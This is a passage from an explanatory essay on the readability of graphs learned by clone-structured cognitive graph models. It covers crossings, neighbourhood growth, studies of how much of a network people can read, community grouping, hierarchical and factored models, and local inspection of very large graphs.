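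The worst case requires all these things to vary independently and to affect what the agent will observe later. If one switch controls all three doors, they have two arrangements instead of eight. If the doors open and shut at random while the agent is away, remembering their old positions doesn't help, so the model doesn't need separate nodes for them. An agent that follows a routine may also encounter very few of the possible combinations. For example, the five-variable image encoder in the last section allows 312.5 million combinations, but the thousand or more symbols it typically produced are a tiny fraction of these.

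### Why rooms are easy to draw

A graph is planar if someone can draw it on a flat page without any lines crossing. The graph of an open floor is planar because a map of the floor is already such a drawing. Raju and colleagues used cubes and buckyballs, but their agents walked only on the surfaces. A graph on the surface of a cube is also planar, because one can make a hole in one face and stretch the rest flat, which distorts the distances but doesn't create any crossings.

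A solid block, by contrast, cannot be drawn flat without crossings. The 7-by-7-by-7 block of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues has 343 locations and 3 × 7 × 7 × 6 = 882 connections between neighbours. A graph with $n$ nodes and no triangles can be drawn without crossings only if it has at most $2n-4$ connections, which is 682 for 343 nodes. The block has no triangles, because each step changes whether the sum of the three coordinates is odd or even, so three steps cannot lead back to the start. It has 200 more connections than the limit of 682, so every flat drawing of it has at least 200 crossings.

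The *Paradise Lost* graph is far worse. The crossing lemma, a standard result, guarantees at least $m^3/(64n^2)$ crossings in any drawing of a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ connections, as long as $m$ is at least $4n$. The graph's 9 million arrows make 4.5 million connections even if every pair of connected states has an arrow in each direction. With 30,000 nodes, any complete drawing therefore has more than a billion crossings.

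Dimension also determines how much space the drawing needs. The layout algorithms are designed to put nodes that are a few steps apart close together on the page. On an open floor, the number of nodes within $r$ steps of a place grows in proportion to $r^2$, as does the area of a circle of radius $r$ on the page. In other worlds, the number of nodes grows faster than that area.

| World | Nodes within 5 steps | Nodes within 10 steps |
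|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 61 | 221 |
| Solid block | 231 | 1,561 |
| Each state leads to three new ones | 364 | 88,573 |

The dimensions that matter for drawing are those of the situation, which can outnumber those of physical space. If an agent and one movable object can each be anywhere on the floor of a room, the situation has four dimensions, two for each position. Adding a second movable object makes it six.

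### How large a graph people can follow

Experiments on other network diagrams give a rough idea of how much people can read. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, asked people to find the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of 25 to 175 nodes. People had significant difficulty with dense graphs of more than 50 nodes, and even with sparse ones of more than 100. Their brain activity suggested that they worked harder as the graphs became more difficult, up to a point where they probably gave up. The graph's overall features, such as its size and number of edge crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the path did.

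By this standard, the 48-location room is comfortably readable, the 87-location map of two overlapping rooms is near the limit, and the solid block is well beyond it. This standard is probably too strict for floor plans, which have no crossings and are already familiar to people. Many passengers find their way on metro maps with hundreds of stations. But a CSCG's graph of a task or a text does have crossings, and people don't already know how to read it.

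Another option is to show the transition table as a grid of cells, where a filled cell means that one node leads to another. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) compared grids with node-link drawings in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*. For graphs with more than 20 nodes, people did better with the grid on most tasks. The exception was finding a path, which is one of the main uses of a map.

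### Grouping the nodes

Combining nodes into groups can make a large graph easier to read. George and colleagues tried this on their maze of 16 rooms, where neither the colours nor the bridges between rooms identify the agent's location. Community detection on the learned graph divided some rooms into two or three communities, but no community included parts of more than one room. When they applied the algorithm again to the graph of communities, it found the four larger groups of rooms that they had built into the maze.

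A reader could start with four groups, open one to see its rooms, and then open a room to see its squares. The planner can use the same levels, finding a route first between groups, then between rooms, then between squares. In tests with random starting points and destinations, this method always produced an efficient route while searching much less of the maze.

Community detection suits this maze because the bridges are narrow. A random walker that chooses equally among the available moves leaves a 6-by-6 room with a single exit on about one step in 121. If the algorithm cuts an open 6-by-6 floor into two equal halves, the walker leaves its half on one step in ten. No place to cut an open floor is much better than the others, so the boundaries will be partly arbitrary. The split rooms in the maze may be a mild form of this problem.

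Most of the model works without the communities. The hierarchical planner uses them, so a map of the communities represents planning faithfully, but the model calculates its predictions and its belief about its location from the full graph. The map can therefore look perfect even when two squares in a room share a clone by mistake.

### Separate graphs for separate levels

A more thorough remedy is to train two smaller models, as *Bridging Cognitive Maps* does for the W-shaped maze and its alternation rule. The upper model, which has learned the rule, selects a corridor. The lower model finds a route there and then passes its location to the upper model.

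Using an upper model for the rule and a lower model for the maze means that their node counts add instead of multiplying. The alternation rule has four stages, so a single graph could need up to four copies of every position in the maze. Two models need, in principle, only one map of the maze plus four nodes for the rule. In an experiment with three rules, the upper graph used four nodes for each rule, while the lower graph stayed the same. Learning a new rule therefore requires retraining only the upper model.

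But the designers chose where to make the division. They gave the upper model only the ends of the corridors and whether there was a reward, and defined its actions as trips to particular corridors. Even so, the upper graph has many more nodes than the rule needs, and the paper's main figure leaves out the extra ones.

Dividing the model also makes errors possible in the connection between its parts. When the researchers stopped the lower model from sending information to the upper one, the agent kept choosing the centre corridor. Neither graph had changed, so someone who inspected only the graphs would have missed the fault.

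The model in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* divides the work further, between two graphs and a table. Its agent has to visit four goals in a fixed order (A, B, C, D) and then start again. The goals move after each block of trials, but their order stays the same. The lower graph is the map of 105 locations with six tile colours, and the upper graph is a cycle of four nodes. The table, called the grounding likelihood, records where each goal currently is.

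Without that table, an agent trained on two blocks learned two separate cycles at the upper level. A single flat graph of locations and goals could need 4 × 105 = 420 nodes for one block and 16,800 for 40 different blocks, compared with 109 nodes for the two graphs. The four-node cycle is easy to read, but it doesn't show where the agent will go without the grounding table, which the agent has to relearn in every block. In a harder task, two of the four goals are in the same place, so the upper model needs two clones to distinguish them.

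Both systems are easier for a person to read than one large graph. But their designers divided the problem into a map and a task before training, so the systems don't show that a CSCG could find such a division in an unfamiliar world.

### Factored maps

Levels also don't solve the problem of the doors and objects, because none of those is a stage in a plan. They are separate facts that can change in any order. A factored model would describe how each one changes:

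$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P(s_i'\mid \mathrm{pa}_i(s),a).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, $a$ is the action and $s_i$ is one variable, such as whether the first door is open. The term $\mathrm{pa}_i(s)$ stands for the few variables that affect the next value of $s_i$. For a door, these might be its current state and the agent's position.

A reader could then have one floor plan of 48 squares, with three of its connections marked as working only if a certain door is open. Each door would have its own two-node graph. To remove the belief that the agent can open the first door from a given square, an overseer would change one rule instead of 9,216 arrows.

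The model's beliefs would be harder to read than its rules. Suppose the agent sees a shut door but can't tell whether it is the first door or the second. Whichever door the agent is at must be shut, but listing the probabilities of each position and each door separately loses this connection. To keep all such connections exactly, the model may need a probability for each of the 884,736 situations, even though its rules are short. An approximate belief would be smaller, but CSCGs would lose one of their strengths, the ability to calculate their beliefs exactly.

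The model would also have to discover which variables to use. In their study of in-context learning, Swaminathan and colleagues trained a flat CSCG on a dataset from a factored world made up of five "concepts", each a hidden Markov model with several hidden variables that change separately. With 50 clones per token, the learned graph had five clusters, one for each concept. With enough context, the model predicted the most likely next token correctly at least 95% of the time. But a flat graph doesn't represent the variables within a concept separately. They can appear only as a repeated pattern of connections, which a reader would have to notice. Using a smaller graph wasn't a good solution either, because accuracy fell below 75% with ten clones per token.

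Factoring a CSCG's hidden state still seems to be a proposal, so nobody knows whether training would find variables that people recognise.

### Can anyone read a graph at the scale of a brain?

Sceptics can argue that even a perfect method for small worlds would not help with the systems people most want to understand. A rat's hippocampus has hundreds of thousands of principal neurons. George and colleagues suggest that a small group of neurons might represent each clone, which would reduce the number of nodes, but probably still leave too many to draw. The nodes would also lack useful labels, because the hippocampus receives signals from other parts of the brain rather than named colours. A reader could know that two nodes share an observation without knowing what the observation was. A large AI system that learned its own symbols would have the same problem.

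One reply is that an inspector needs to see only part of the graph at a time, just as someone using a road map of a country looks at one route or town. The inspector could ask which nodes the agent can reach from its present state, which routes lead to a goal, or which histories lead to a particular node. In a CSCG, the answers come from the same table that the model uses.

This works well however large the graph is, if each node has few successors. In a grid of any size, at most 13 nodes are within two steps of a given square, counting the square itself. In the *Paradise Lost* graph, with 300 arrows per node, two steps could lead to 90,000 nodes if they were all different, which is three times as many as the graph contains. If the inspector used only the transitions on the decoded path, two steps would typically lead to fewer than 200. So local inspection of a large text model is plausible,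 but the inspector would first have to remove most of the weak arrows and check that the model still predicts well without them.

Local questions also reveal only the problems that somebody thinks to ask about, so they lose the main advantage of a drawing. A program could recover some of that advantage by searching the graph for unusual connections and showing them to a person. In the model of list operations, the most useful connections to check are those from its 65 instructions to the operations. A person could check which operation each instruction leads to without looking at the rest of the graph. That would catch the error in which an instruction to flip a list leads to repeating its items. This check is possible because the researchers wrote the instructions and know what each should do. No such list of correct connections exists for a model of ordinary English.
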